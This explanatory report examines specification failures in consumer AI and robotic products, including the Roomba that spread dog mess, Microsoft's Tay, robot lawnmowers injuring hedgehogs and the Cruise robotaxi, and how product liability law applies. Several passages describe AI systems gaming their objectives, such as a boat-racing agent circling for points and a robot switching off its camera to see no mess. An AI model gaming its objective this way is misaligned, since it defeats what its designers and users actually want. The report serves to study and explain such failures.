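# Specification failures in consumer AI products, and how product liability law treats them

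## What happened when a robot vacuum spread dog mess through a house?

A specification failure is harm that arises because a product's objective, or the rules and examples that convey it, does not capture what people wanted. A machine can run exactly as its makers intended and still ruin a carpet, because nobody designed it to treat a ruined carpet as a bad result. Such failures occur in household robots, cars and phone apps. They are difficult for product liability law because liability usually depends on whether a product was defective, and a machine that did what it was built to do is not defective in the everyday sense. The best-known example happened in a family home in Arkansas in the summer of 2016.

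Jesse and Kelly Newton, who lived in Little Rock according to Fox News' *The strange tale of the Roomba 'pooptastrophe'*, had set their Roomba, a robot vacuum sold by iRobot, to clean at 1.30 every morning. One night they forgot to let their puppy, Evie, out before bed, and some time after midnight she fouled the living-room rug. The robot started on schedule, drove through the mess and kept cleaning. Jesse Newton described the result in a Facebook post of 9 August, which *Getting a Robot Vacuum for the Holidays?* (Frake, 2016) reproduced at length. The wheels had left trails 25 feet long, and there was mess on the floorboards, furniture legs, rugs and toy boxes. Newton found out at about 3 a.m., when his four-year-old son climbed into the parents' bed smelling of dog mess. He found the robot in the middle of the floor with its green light still on.

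He spent the next three hours cleaning, according to the summary of his post in BuzzFeed News' *This Couple Learned The Hard Way*. He also put the robot in the bath with its battery still inside, which ruined it. The shop where he bought the $400 machine replaced it under a lifetime warranty. Facebook users shared the post more than 326,000 times, according to KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral*.

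### Why the mess spread

A Roomba's brush picks up dirt by flicking it. Joe Jones, one of the robot's inventors, recalls in *Don't Fear the Robot* (2020) that he discovered this late in the first model's development, after a prototype ran over some test dirt and left it behind. He scattered crushed Cheerios on a glass table and watched from underneath as the brush threw them into a chaotic cloud. Some landed in the bin, some lodged in the brush and some bounced back onto the floor. The team had assumed that the bristles carried particles round to the bin. Extending the cover behind the brush gave particles that missed the bin a second chance of being collected. Suction played a small part, since the first Roomba's vacuum motor ran on three watts, compared with about 1,400 for an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

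All of this depends on dirt that is dry, light and loose. Soft matter sticks to the bristles, and the turning brush wipes it back onto the floor. The tread that gives the wheels grip also picks up the mess and prints it on the floor again with each rotation. The wheels of the Roomba 600, a model of that period, were 72 millimetres across, according to iRobot's (2015) technical specification for hobbyists, so one rotation covered about 23 centimetres and a 25-foot trail took about 34 rotations.

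The robot carried the mess from room to room because of how it steered. Until 2015, Roombas moved "more or less randomly", according to MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015), driving straight until they met an obstacle and then turning in a new direction. Given enough time, a robot that moves like this passes over nearly all of the floor it can reach, which helps it collect dust but also spreads whatever is on its wheels.

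The robot kept going because it had no sensor that would make it stop for the mess. The Roomba 600 could detect bumps, walls, drops, a hanging wheel, the current in its motors and the amount of dirt coming in. It measured dirt with a small plate that produces an electrical pulse whenever a particle hits it. In iRobot's patent for this device, *Debris sensor for cleaning apparatus*, more pulses mean more debris, and the robot can respond by working over the spot or steering towards the dirtier side. The specification gives the reading as one number between 0 and 255, and no value indicates the wrong kind of dirt. A soft smear may have struck the plate too gently to register. If lumps did hit it, the programmed response was to clean that patch harder. Another owner, a neuroscientist called Becca, described what looks very like this response. Her Roomba had zigzagged over one spot until it left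 a large asterisk on the floor.

The conditions that halted the machine concerned its own ability to move and sweep. iRobot's manual for the 600 series lists error messages for jammed brushes, stuck wheels, dirty drop sensors and an empty battery. A Roomba smeared with dog mess whose wheels and brushes still turned met none of these conditions. The solid green light that so annoyed Newton meant that the battery was full, according to the manual's chart.

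A more expensive model would probably have done no better. The price of Newton's robot suggests that it had no camera, because Ackerman reported in *iRobot Roomba 960 Is a More Affordable VSLAM Vacuum* that the camera-equipped 900 series cost $700 to $900. But those cameras only mapped the house. MIT Technology Review noted that the Roomba 980, then the newest model, could not recognise objects.

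### What iRobot told owners

"Quite honestly, we see this a lot," an iRobot spokesman told the Guardian about such accidents, in remarks that Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People's Homes* reprinted. He advised owners not to schedule the vacuum if their dogs might make such a mess, and said iRobot's engineers knew of the problem but had not yet solved it. In 2021, the company released a model that detects and avoids pet waste, with a replacement guarantee. Becca said the same accident had happened to her five to ten times in two years.

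*Robot Vacuums Are on the Rise* (Farber, 2016) reported that iRobot had sold more than 14 million Roombas by that November. Even a rare accident would therefore have brought the company a steady stream of complaints, so "a lot" does not establish how common the accident was. It also happened with other robot vacuums. Consumer Reports' *How to Clean a Robotic Vacuum* mentions followers whose robots had spread a sick pet's vomit as well as dog mess.

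Following the spokesman's advice would also have meant giving up much of what makes a robot vacuum convenient. The 600 series manual explains how to schedule a run for every day of the week. It tells owners not to use the robot on "anything wet" and to supervise pets while it is cleaning, but it never mentions pet waste. iRobot had plainly thought about animals, because the manual recommends that homes with pets use a beacon to keep the robot away from food and water bowls. According to BuzzFeed News, the Newtons had no idea that a Roomba could spread a puppy's mess this way.

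### Objectives, proxies and rules

An objective is what someone builds, trains or tells a system to achieve. According to Jones, any robot vacuum has two objectives, to avoid getting stuck and to visit every part of the floor. Visiting every part of the floor is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the maker really wants, which is a clean floor. The first Roomba could not tell whether a room was clean, but it could keep moving with its brush turning until it had probably been everywhere. The proxy works for dust, because more coverage means a cleaner floor. In the Newtons' house, the robot was spreading dog mess, so every additional metre it covered made the floor dirtier.

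Engineers can give a machine an objective in two main ways. One is to write rules by hand, as Jones did. In his simplified account, one rule, Cruise, always sends the motors a forward command. A second, Escape, monitors the bumper and spins the robot away from whatever it has hit. When the two conflict, a short piece of code gives priority to Escape. The real robot had more rules, but iRobot's patent describes the same arrangement, with a fixed set of behaviours in permanent memory and a priority scheme for choosing among them.

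The other way is training, in which a system learns from examples. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explain it with the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The designer writes an objective function, a formula whose result rises with the number of errors the system makes. Training then gradually adjusts the system's internal numbers to lower that result. Here too the designer works with a proxy, because the formula counts errors on old puzzles while the designer wants correct answers on new ones. The designer finds out only in deployment, when real people use the system, whether doing well on the old puzzles means doing well on new ones.

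The Roomba of 2016 ran largely on hand-written rules. VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes*, based on interviews with iRobot's chief executive and its technology chief, describes the early models as running on simple programmed patterns such as spirals and wall-following. It attributes advances in later products to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A specification can therefore fail without any machine learning, whenever someone sets down in advance what a machine should do and following those instructions gives a bad result.

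### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner distinguish between the ideal specification (what a designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). Their example is a robot that moves a mug. Ideally, it delivers the mug in good time and breaks nothing on the way. The design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong destination. The revealed specification is how the robot then behaves. Their brief concerns machine learning, but they also apply the scheme to office training courses that staff attend and ignore, so it easily extends to a vacuum with hand-written rules.

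| Level | The Newtons' Roomba |
|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Leave the floor cleaner than before, and do no damage to the house |
| Design specification | Cover the reachable floor with brushes turning, work harder where particles strike the sensor, avoid drops, do not get stuck |
| Revealed specification | On dry dirt, a cleaner floor; on soft mess, trails through the house |

The problem is the gap between the first row and the second. As far as Newton's account shows, the robot carried out its program well, so a more reliable one would only have spread the mess more thoroughly.

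The robot had no sensor that could detect dog mess, and without one a rule against driving through it would have been useless. But the maker decides which sensors to build in. According to Jones, equipment for tracking the robot's position would have added more than $1,000 to the cost around 2000, so the team designed a robot that did not need it. Jones holds that a successful robot contains only the minimum of parts and code for its task. That minimum depends on who defines the task. For iRobot's engineers it was picking up household dirt, while the Newtons wanted a machine that they could leave alone at night in a house with a puppy.

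Rudner and Toner list situations that designers did not foresee as one reason design specifications go wrong. By the time of Newton's case, iRobot was often hearing of Roombas running into dog mess, so this reason cannot explain his case, though it may explain the first such case.

### What a court would ask

Newton had no need to sue, because the shop replaced his robot. Had he sued over the ruined rug, his claim would have fallen under product liability, the law that decides when those who make or sell a product must pay for the harm it does. In general, a claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Newton would have had a better claim for the rug than for the robot, because he broke the robot himself by putting it in the bath, contrary to the manual, and the law usually leaves damage to the product itself to warranties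 and contracts. A claimant may be able to sue for negligence, under strict liability, or both. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by doing too little about repeated complaints. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it took every reasonable care. The claimant must still prove the defect, and whether a vacuum that worked as designed can have one depends on how the law judges the design.

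## What counts as a specification failure, and what does not?

Machines also do harm because a part breaks, a programmer makes a mistake, the task is too difficult for them, or somebody uses them to do damage. These causes need different repairs. For example, a new motor won't fix a vacuum that has the wrong instructions. The cause also matters to a claimant who has to prove a defect.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a commonly cited classification. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, but the resulting system produced harmful and unexpected results. It groups accidents by the point at which things went wrong, and illustrates each group with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

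### Three sources of accidents

A designer may give a robot the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the objective gives the vase no value. This is a side effect, meaning harm to something the objective does not mention. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but listing everything a robot could damage in an office may not be feasible. An objective can also contain a loophole. For example, a robot rewarded when it sees no mess might switch off its camera. In both cases, the objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

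Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but it isn't practical to check the robot's behaviour against it very often. The office robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside. The staff could tell it what to do with every object, but answering would take up their day, so the robot asks occasionally and has to guess the rest. It guesses by extrapolating, which means applying what it learned in some cases to cases that nobody covered.

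A robot can also cause harm because it has learned from too little or badly chosen data, or with a model too simple for the task, even if its objective is right and it would behave well with perfect beliefs. For example, methods it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues also include harm that happens while a system is still learning, as when a robot experimenting with mopping puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

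### Narrow and wide senses

In the narrow sense, a specification failure occurs only when a system is given the wrong objective. The series of briefs to which Rudner and Toner contributed uses this sense and treats robustness (coping with unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and assurance (people's ability to monitor and control a system) as separate subjects.

There is a good technical reason to separate specification failures from robustness failures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small simulated worlds for testing learning agents, points out that a robustness problem makes reward harder to earn, so training pushes an agent to overcome it. Training does not push an agent to correct a faulty reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to these tests with newer systems, describes the robustness tasks as ones in which the agent's reward equals the measure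 of safety. In one of them, the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water, so an agent that learns to score well also learns to avoid the water.

Specification and robustness problems can look identical to a product's owner. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that breaks a vase because its objective doesn't account for vases, which is a specification problem. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robustness problem, in which a robot vacuum breaks a vase because its training included no vases and it has no information that they are fragile. In both cases, the maker chose the objective and the training examples.

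The wider sense is therefore more useful for consumer products, and this report uses it from here on. It covers harm from a wrong objective and harm from rules or examples that convey the right objective poorly, including rules that leave cases out and examples that are too few or badly chosen. It does not cover harm from a model that is too weak to learn from good examples.

A definition of specification failure can also be too broad. *CSETv0*, a coding scheme for the AI Incident Database's public collection of AI failures, counts as "specification" any behaviour that did not match the true intentions of the designer or operator, which describes nearly every accident. Coders who applied the scheme to 100 incidents marked 45 as specification, 35 as robustness, 16 as assurance and 22 as unknown. The labels add up to 118, so some incidents received more than one, and the 45 cannot be read as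 a count of wrong objectives.

### Gaming, weak ability, broken parts and misuse

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The standard example is a laboratory experiment described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

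The boat harmed nobody, so this was gaming without a specification failure. The Newtons' Roomba was a case of specification failure without gaming, because it used no loophole or shortcut and cleaned that night as it did on any other. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna's earlier list of cases, limits the term "specification gaming" to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor.

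To distinguish a lack of ability from a wrong objective, it helps to ask what a better system would do. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, so correct specification can matter more as systems improve. Failures of ability, by contrast, become less likely as systems improve. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google search for what to do during a seizure that returned advice on what *not* to do, because the language model behind it could not handle negation. The objective, to answer the question, was sound, and a more capable model would have met it. But no amount of data or computing power will make some tasks possible, such as Raji and colleagues' example of inferring from a person's face whether they are a criminal.

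A broken part is not a specification failure, because it makes the product depart from its maker's plan. For example, if a robot vacuum falls downstairs because its drop sensor has died, it has failed to do what the maker specified, which was to stop at edges. A coding error may affect every unit sold, but it is not a specification failure either, because the code differs from what the programmer meant to write.

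The line is less clear when learning is involved. Krakovna and colleagues count it as gaming when a simulated robot exploits a simulator bug, for instance by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground instead of walking. The bug is a slip, but the designers also wrongly assumed that the simulated physics would prevent such movement. Raji and colleagues describe a formula that Idaho used to set limits on disabled people's Medicaid assistance. Its developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical entries. Raji and colleagues call this an implementation failure because the plan may have been reasonable. It is a specification failure in the wider sense if the remaining records misrepresented what people needed.

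Misuse means using a product for a harmful purpose. Raji and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks from interactions that the designers did not plan for. Police in Las Vegas, for example, were not trying to break their facial recognition system, but they used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's searches, which raised the risk of false matches. Raji and colleagues argue that designers can prevent such use with instructions, warnings or error messages, and that a system without them does not function properly. A user's mistake therefore does not always relieve the maker of responsibility.

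### Three diagnoses of the Roomba

The Roomba's accident has at least three plausible diagnoses.

One diagnosis is that the robot's rules in effect rewarded coverage but included no penalty for ruining a rug. Oregon State University classifies the accident this way in a repository of negative side effects, noting that the robot completed its assigned cleaning cycle while smearing the mess. Another diagnosis is that iRobot designed the brushes and the dirt response for dry debris and included no rule for anything soft. The last is that the robot lacked a necessary sensor, which makes the accident look like a lack of ability.

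Each diagnosis names something the robot lacked and needed to avoid the harm, so choosing between them depends partly on which repair one has in mind. A penalty for smearing would have needed a sensor to trigger it, and a sensor would have had no effect without a rule for responding to what it detected. iRobot supplied both in its 2021 robot and built more than 100 models of dog mess to train the camera system, according to Boing Boing's *iRobot built over 100 models of dog poop*.

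iRobot decided that the robot should keep going in a house it could not sense properly. Blaming the missing sensor leaves out that decision. It is also the diagnosis most favourable to a maker, because it suggests that the technology was not ready.

### Tay: misuse or poor planning?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The next day, Fortune (2016) quoted the company's pitch that Tay would "engage and entertain" people and get smarter the more they chatted with it. In a follow-up, Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, started offensive conversations with Tay, which was soon producing racist and sexist posts of its own. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

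Microsoft at first described this as misuse, blaming "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. But two days after the launch, Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not explain what the oversight was.

Professional incident coders have not settled what counts as a specification failure either. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, they marked Tay as a failure of specification, robustness and assurance. A program separately labeled the AI as the main cause and the intent as "unintentional". The intent label is accurate only for Microsoft, since the pranksters plainly acted on purpose.

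Both readings are partly right. The users were malicious, and Microsoft's design let what they typed shape how Tay talked. But the misuse reading is the weaker defence, because Microsoft had invited the public to supply Tay's examples and, on Lee's account, expected some of the public to behave badly. Tay was a specification failure in the wider sense, because the examples that taught it how to talk did not convey how Microsoft wanted it to talk.

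### Why a gap is not enough

Almost every objective differs in some way from what people want, so an investigator who looks for a gap will usually find one. Finding a gap does not show that it caused the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out this point formally for human extinction, but the reasoning applies just as well to consumer products such as vacuum cleaners.

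Let π be one way a machine could behave. G<sub>S</sub>(π) is the score the specified objective gives this behaviour, and G<sub>H</sub>(π) is the score it deserves by the standard people intended. The two scores can differ for every behaviour without causing harm. If G<sub>S</sub> = aG<sub>H</sub> + b, where a is positive, both rank all behaviours in the same order, so the same behaviour scores highest under each. For example, measuring clean floor in square feet instead of square metres changes the scores but not the machine's decisions.

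The gap is a possible defect only if at least one behaviour with the highest G<sub>S</sub> is unacceptable by the intended standard. Even then, it may cause no harm, because a safeguard may block the behaviour or the machine may never have learned to maximise its objective. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that investigators should trace a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction between them, rather than automatically blame the objective.

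They also work out how much harm a small gap can do. If the two scores never differ by more than ε for any behaviour open to the machine, the behaviour that looks best by G<sub>S</sub> can fall short of the truly best one by at most 2ε, because G<sub>S</sub> may overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. This is reassuring only if the gap is small for everything the machine might do, and a maker normally knows only that it was small in tests. For example, covering the floor is nearly the same as cleaning it in a dusty house, but if a rug is fouled, the robot that covers the most floor does the most damage.

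### Do accidents really come from objectives?

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, raise a more basic objection to the classification. They compared three of Amodei and colleagues' problems with real events and found that a technical malfunction was rarely central to the official explanations.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed fatally into a truck near Williston, Florida. The system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden it, but the National Transportation Safety Board named over-reliance on automation as a key cause and found that Tesla's monitoring of drivers' hands on the wheel did not keep them engaged. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe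 argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where failures were to be expected and the safety measures around them mattered most.

They also question whether "accident" is always the right word. Netflix exposed customers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. The company stood to gain from better recommendations, while its customers bore the privacy risk. Rudner and Toner also acknowledge that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent.

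Raji and Dobbe's remaining case fits the classification better than they suggest, because it is bad extrapolation from limited data, much as Amodei and colleagues describe it. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Then a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. It had been approved on results from 55 patients, but only four of them had lung cancer, which was too few to change Watson's recommendations.

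Newer evidence gives qualified support to the emphasis on engineering practice. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 failures of working AI systems by the component boundary where each began. Retrieving information accounted for 38, generating text for 31, using tools for 29, coordinating steps for 28 and joining components together for 24. Typical faults were endless retries and mismatched data types. None of the five categories is a wrong objective, but grouping failures by component boundary, as the study did after an initial round of coding, leaves no place for one. The study also included only systems with at least two interacting AI components.

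Raji and Dobbe want categories to come from real cases, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) applies the same requirement to AI agents. It also notes that incident reports are especially inconsistent in recording interactions between the system and its users, which Raji and Dobbe consider neglected. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), definitions of an incident also differ on whether to include harm that never happened. Categories should be based on real cases, but the records do not yet show what share of accidents starts with an objective.

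The three-way classification still explains what went wrong inside the machine, but explaining why the fault reached customers requires looking at the company. Both explanations apply to the Roomba. Its rules gave no weight to the rug, and iRobot knew about such accidents but kept selling a scheduling feature whose instructions did not mention them. A design claim would focus on the rules, and a negligence claim would focus on what iRobot did once it knew about the accidents.

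### A diagnostic test

Amodei and colleagues' phrase about perfect learning suggests a test for a wrong objective. The test is whether the harm would still have happened if the machine had perfectly pursued the objective its maker actually built in, with every part working and every relevant fact available.

| Case | Objective | Would perfect pursuit still have caused the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The Newtons' Roomba | Cover the reachable floor with the brushes turning | Yes. Knowing about the mess would not have changed the route |
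| Google's seizure advice | Answer the question | No. The model misread the material |
| Vacuum with a dead drop sensor | Clean the floor and stop at edges | No. A part failed |
| Tay, as a learner | Talk like the people who talk to it | Yes. The pranksters were among those people |
| Tay, as advertised | Engage and entertain through playful conversation | Probably not, for most of the public |

The two answers for Tay differ because they are based on different objectives. An advertisement describes what the maker hoped for, but the test depends on the design specification, which outsiders often have to infer from how the product behaved.

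A "no" rules out a wrong objective, but the rules or examples used to convey the objective may still have been at fault, so they also need checking under the wider sense of specification failure. A "no" also doesn't mean the product is safe. Before the 2014 recall of a Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector, users could silence the alarm by waving at it, and the company found in testing that other movements could switch it off by accident. The objective was not at fault, because perfect detection of waves would have removed the danger. But no sensor detects waves perfectly, as Raji and colleagues point out, and the detector had no backup to keep the alarm on when its sensor was wrong.

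## What happens when the objective leaves something out?

An objective that mentions only the task puts no limit on side effects such as the office robot's broken vase, so the machine will do any amount of damage if that improves its performance on the task even slightly.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a garden by two routes. The fast route scores 10 on the task and does 3 units of damage to the flowerbeds. The slow route scores 9 and does none. The robot's objective counts only the task score, so the robot takes the fast route. If the owner would subtract 2 points for each unit of damage, the fast route is worth 10 − (3 × 2) = 4 to the owner, while the slow one is worth 9. By taking the fast route to gain one point on the task, the robot leaves the owner five points worse off.

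The maker would not have needed to know the exact price of a flower. If the penalty per unit of damage is c, the fast route scores 10 − 3c, so the slow route is better whenever c is more than a third. A penalty of 0.5, a quarter of the real cost, would have sent the robot along the slow route. In this example, a rough penalty is enough as long as the objective includes the damage and the robot can detect it.

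Makers leave things out of an objective for several reasons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to people drafting a contract, who also have to turn what they want into terms that somebody can carry out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list designer error, things that are hard to measure and high engineering costs. Leaving something out because of engineering costs is more of a choice than the other two. Omissions often have more than one of these causes.

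### Why further optimisation can make things worse

In the garden example, the robot made one choice and caused no further loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a robot that keeps improving its score on an incomplete list of goals. People care about several features of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is always better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature has a minimum value. The robot continues until its score is as high as possible.

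Their first result is that if the robot ever settles, it leaves every feature omitted from its objective at the lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

This may do little harm if the floor is not very low. The second result gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Under these conditions, for any level of well-being, however poor, there is a floor low enough that the robot will leave well-being below that level. This holds whichever features the designer listed and whatever method the robot uses to optimise.

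Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four valued features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designer includes only the first two in the objective and the others cannot fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each included feature and none of the rest, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, the total value rose at first, because the early trades were worth making, and then fell. A maker who stopped checking during the rise would have concluded that the objective was good.

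Few household products optimise nearly this hard. A robotic lawnmower follows its rules until its working hours end, so the theorem does not predict what it will do to the wildlife in a garden. The theorem applies better to systems that keep adjusting themselves, such as feeds tuned for engagement. The model also assumes that protecting an omitted feature eventually reduces performance on the task. In practice the reduction can be small. In the garden example, avoiding all the damage lowered the score by one point out of ten.

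Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted feature exactly as it found it, so that any gain in the features its objective lists is a real gain. This requires the robot to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things, which they concede is difficult. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time listing what they currently care about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Once a product is on sale, a revision usually comes after somebody has noticed the harm, and some harms are easy to miss.

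### Lawnmowers and hedgehogs

A robotic lawnmower's objective is to keep the grass short within a marked area. Many owners run theirs after dark, when nobody is using the lawn and hedgehogs come out to feed on it. The objective does not account for hedgehogs, except as obstacles if the mower detects them.

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models of robotic lawn mower on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They tested each model on four hedgehogs, from dependent young to large adults, with each animal in three positions, for a total of 216 tests.

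No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 grams at all, though most of these were small enough to pass under the blades. Rasmussen and colleagues excluded the tests in which a mower passed over a young hedgehog without visible damage. The blades injured the hedgehog in 45 of the remaining 180 tests. The injuries ranged from small punctures to disembowelment and, in one case, partial decapitation.

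Injury rates varied widely by model. A Gardena Sileno Life caused no injuries in ten counted tests, while a Honda Miimo HRM 3000 caused eight in nine. Mowers with fixed blades injured the hedgehog in 54 percent of tests, compared with 14 percent for those with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. European safety rules already required the blades to stop when something lifted the machine, and in some tests this prevented injury.

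In a second round, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 models. The team had offered to include various manufacturers' products, but only Husqvarna and STIHL supplied machines. One mower seemed to avoid a hedgehog from a distance, but it ran onto the animal when the test was repeated. Newer models generally did less harm. This time no technical feature clearly predicted injury. That appears to contradict the earlier finding on blades, but only two of the 19 models had fixed blades, so the second study could hardly have confirmed the difference.

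Neither study shows how often mowers injure hedgehogs in real gardens. The researchers steered the mowers straight at dead animals, whereas a live hedgehog can run at up to 50 metres a minute. Husqvarna gave its mowers' top speeds as 21 to 39 metres a minute. SmartHome Kompass' *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben* (2026) attributes a count of 370 reported cut injuries in 16 months, 47 percent of them fatal, to Germany's Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research. The count includes only animals that people found and reported. Stadt Cottbus' *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot des nächtlichen Betriebes von Mährobotern im Stadtgebiet Cottbus/Chóśebuz* (2026), a German city's ban on running robot mowers at night, notes that injured hedgehogs crawl silently into hiding, where people find them hours or days later or not at all. An owner may therefore not notice that the mower has injured one.

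#### Standards and bans

Rasmussen and colleagues used their results to design a safety test for the European standard on robotic mowers. Each mower would encounter dummy hedgehogs of two sizes, 60 times per size. It would fail if it caused a single injury, and it could be labelled hedgehog-safe only if it never drove over a dummy. In a 2025 paper on a possible ban, the administration of Karlsruhe, another German city, noted that no standards existed for mowers proven harmless to animals.

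Some local authorities in Germany have restricted when owners can run robotic mowers. Since October 2024, Cologne has banned their use from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise, according to a leaflet from Stadt Köln. Bremen introduced a ban with the same hours in October 2025, as did Cottbus in April 2026. The district of Kassel introduced a night-time ban in July 2026, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026). Bremen's order, *Allgemeinverfügung bezüglich des nächtlichen Betriebsverbotes von Mährobotern* (Senatorin für Umwelt, Klima und Wissenschaft), allows an exemption for anyone who can prove that their mower poses no risk of injury to small wild animals, which gives manufacturers some reason to build such a mower.

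Other authorities have declined to ban robotic mowing at night. Stadt Karlsruhe's *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (2026) points out that German law already forbids injuring wild animals without good reason, and that the city had received no reports of hedgehogs hurt by mowers. If injured hedgehogs hide, the absence of reports is weak evidence that they are safe. Germany has no explicit national ban. The previous government drafted one, but its successor has not pursued it, although the association of German cities called for a ban in January 2026. Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a night-time ban in November 2026, arguing that harming hedgehogs is already a crime and that the authorities lack the staff to enforce a ban. The cantonal parliament has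 yet to decide.

Cologne's leaflet attributes the problem to mowers not recognising hedgehogs as obstacles. None of the machines in the 2021 tests recognised them, but some still caused no injuries, so poor sensing did not make injury inevitable. A mower with a clock can also stay indoors at night without detecting hedgehogs at all. The omission may have begun as an oversight, but since the 2021 results, a maker that sells a harmful model for unrestricted night use has done so by choice. Better sensing is also being developed. SmartHome Kompass reports that eufy showed a mower in 2026 that uses thermal imaging to recognise hedgehogs in the dark.

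### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's software was meant to choose between pulling over and making an emergency stop based on the kind of collision. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why it chose wrongly. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. But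 when the taxi hit her, the software classified the impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane.

Exponent found three errors behind this choice, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position.

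Cruise gave a similar explanation when it recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. In the filing, quoted by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise said that after some collisions the car might try to leave the traffic lane "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". It added that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise itself described the problem as a defect.

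According to Exponent, this was mainly a limit of sensing. The software had a right response available and would have selected it with accurate information, so the objective was not wrong in the narrow sense. But the rule for pulling over relied on the software's classification of the impact, so it could move the car before anyone had established where the injured person was. A rule that kept the car still whenever it lost track of a pedestrian it had just been following would have protected her despite all three errors. The filing's description of the missing case suggests an oversight in the rules as well, although pulling over was a deliberate choice to get the car out of traffic.

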